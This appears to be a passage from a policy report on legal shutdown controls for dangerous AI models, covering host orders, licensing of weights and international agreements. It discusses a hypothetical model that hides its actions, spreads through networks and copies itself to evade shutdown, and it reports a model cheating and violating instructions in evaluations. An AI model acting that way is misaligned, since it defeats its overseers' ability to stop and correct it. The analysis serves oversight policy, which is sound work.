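Suppose a model pursues a goal its operator did not set, hides its actions and spreads through other companies' networks. Unlike a criminal, the operator would want to stop it, so the danger is that the operator notices too late or misjudges the signs. OpenAI misjudged the signs in June, when its staff saw suspicious activity but let the test continue.

Open-weight models can behave this way too. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating its instructions in one evaluation and completing multistage attacks in another. A small company that runs such a model may have no one watching it at night. The company may also have made the model less safe without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can weaken a model's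 safety training by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often fail to detect the change.

The more serious gap concerns models inside the labs, because the most capable models are there before anyone else can use them. An unreleased model may be months ahead of any open-weight one, and outsiders who might raise the alarm do not know it exists. The lab normally holds every copy, so a shutdown would work as long as the model had not copied itself elsewhere. A duty to maintain shutdown controls would therefore be effective and fairly easy to meet. SB 1047 would have imposed this duty, but H.R. 9917 might not.

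In this scenario, extending the duty to expensive internal models would do more than trying to reach every private copy of weaker models. The lab would also need to report warning signs quickly, so that an outside official could order a stop if the lab misjudged them.

### The case for tolerating some gaps

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare for them instead of relying on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on preventing their spread. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it "must become central". Uren goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to focus on better cybersecurity to prepare for a world where anyone can run a model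 as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

This argument is strongest for cyberattacks. Once a hospital fixes a flaw, no model can exploit it, whoever holds the weights. Defenders can also use AI for the repairs. Those with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Better network security would also make it harder for a model acting on its own to spread.

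But repairs take time, and attackers can learn from them. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Browser updates arrive within weeks, but a hospital may take years to replace an old scanner. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Orders to hosts could extend that time a little, so they complement resilience.

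Resilience is less reassuring for biological weapons. Better disease monitoring and faster vaccine production would reduce the harm from an outbreak, but people could die while a new vaccine was still in trials. A strategy that accepts wide access to models that give dangerous biological help would have to rely on screening materials and on the difficulty of laboratory work.

A broad shutdown duty could also concentrate power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If only a few licensed companies could hold powerful models, the government and those companies could decide who used them and on what terms. This worry is realistic because the June order restricted one lab's models while leaving comparable ones alone.

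Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar case against letting one company control access to AI. Its examples include speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone with no signal. Independent copies can also serve as a backup if an official shuts down a hosted model by mistake, since a hospital running its own copy could keep using it.

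These arguments are strong against a duty on everyone who has weights, but much weaker against orders to hosts. A small host that had to stop one dangerous model could keep offering hundreds of others, and it would need no permission to start operating. The answer to favouritism is to publish a standard for orders, apply it to all comparable models and let a court review it.

### Remedies that leave possession unlicensed

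For cloud resale, the simplest remedy is to place the shutdown duty by law on whichever company runs the copy, regardless of its revenue. Contracts could help until such a law passes. TechTarget notes that some companies already add terms resembling a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors. But these terms protect the customer that negotiated them, and a contract between a lab and a cloud company works only if one of them wants to use it.

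Giving an official the power to order any host to stop running a named model would close much of the gap left by published weights. The same power would work for stolen and distilled models, because the official would not have to prove who trained them. Capability tests could identify dangerous models that were cheap to train. Duties on the owners of computing power would help when a customer rents bare servers.

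A duty to shut down a dangerous model after an official warning could cover every private copy, not only stolen ones. This possession-based duty would be mild, since nobody would have to register or build controls in advance. It would suit a bank or university that did not know its copy was dangerous, but it would not work against a holder the authority could not find.

The other way to deal with private copies is to prevent them. Requiring approval before release would do this directly. Z.ai took a smaller step by withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers release more capable models openly only after showing they have reduced the risks. Their system would not restrict small models, but it depends on tests that predict what people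 will later do with a model.

### Licences to possess weights

A licensing law would make it illegal to hold the weights of certain models without permission. Its main benefit would be a list of holders, which would let officials contact every licensed holder the same day they discovered a danger. They could also treat any other copy as illegal without showing that its owner meant harm.

Nuclear regulation is a familiar example of control by possession. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses companies and laboratories that hold plutonium or enriched uranium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check declared stocks in many countries. Inspectors can compare what a plant received, what it shipped and what remains. The records should show a shortfall if eight kilograms of plutonium are missing, which is roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.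 Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a theft by copying would not produce a shortfall.

Weights are more like pathogens, which can also multiply. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by mail. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had ordered them. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it also required people who already possessed them to register. Laboratories that hold the listed pathogens must now have government approval, put their staff through background checks and report losses immediately. These rules would suit weights better because they depend more on knowing who has access than on measuring quantities.

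The pathogen rules also show the limits of licensing. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an army laboratory authorised to work with anthrax, so a list of approved holders does not remove the risk from insiders. In 2002, researchers in New York made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA they had ordered by mail, so someone can make a new sample even if a government controls every existing one. Distillation and independent training present the same problem for AI models.

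A licensing requirement would also end open release for the models it covered, because a developer cannot post a file for everyone if each downloader needs permission. In the United States, this effective ban on publishing weights would raise constitutional problems. The requirement would also be very hard to apply to models that are already public. Officials could give holders time to register or delete their copies, but they could not confirm that a copy was gone without searching private computers.

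A licence could still make sense for a small number of unreleased models with a demonstrated ability to help cause mass deaths. The holders would be a few labs, cloud companies and government agencies, many of which already guard the weights for commercial reasons. Requiring a licence for every large model would cover thousands of businesses and researchers, and would do little against the criminals who worry lawmakers most.

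### International agreement

Any national remedy applies only within that country's borders. If American hosts removed a dangerous model, customers could send their requests to servers abroad, and a foreign developer could publish a new version.

Governments have made little progress on common rules. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on open-weight models. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration that supported open-source AI without distinguishing advanced models from other models. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

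MacCarthy thinks agreement with China is possible if the aim is "clear, narrow, and technical". He points out that the two countries' police already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He suggests that AI safety talks planned for September 2026 could be a starting point for work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

Shutdown could be one such narrow aim. Each government could name an office to receive warnings about specific models, each with evidence of the danger and a digital fingerprint of the file. The office would then order domestic hosts and download sites to remove the model within an agreed time, perhaps 48 hours. Neither side would have to give up its open-weight industry or admit inspectors to its labs. Criminals using a Chinese model could attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones, so Beijing would have its own reason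 to cooperate.

Governments would find it much harder to agree on copies they hold themselves. Neither military would give up a model that was good at hacking, and neither could verify the other's promise to delete one, since a copy fits on a few disks. A treaty modelled on nuclear inspections would therefore be hard to make work. An agreement on public hosts would not need that kind of trust, because each side could check whether the other's companies were still selling access.
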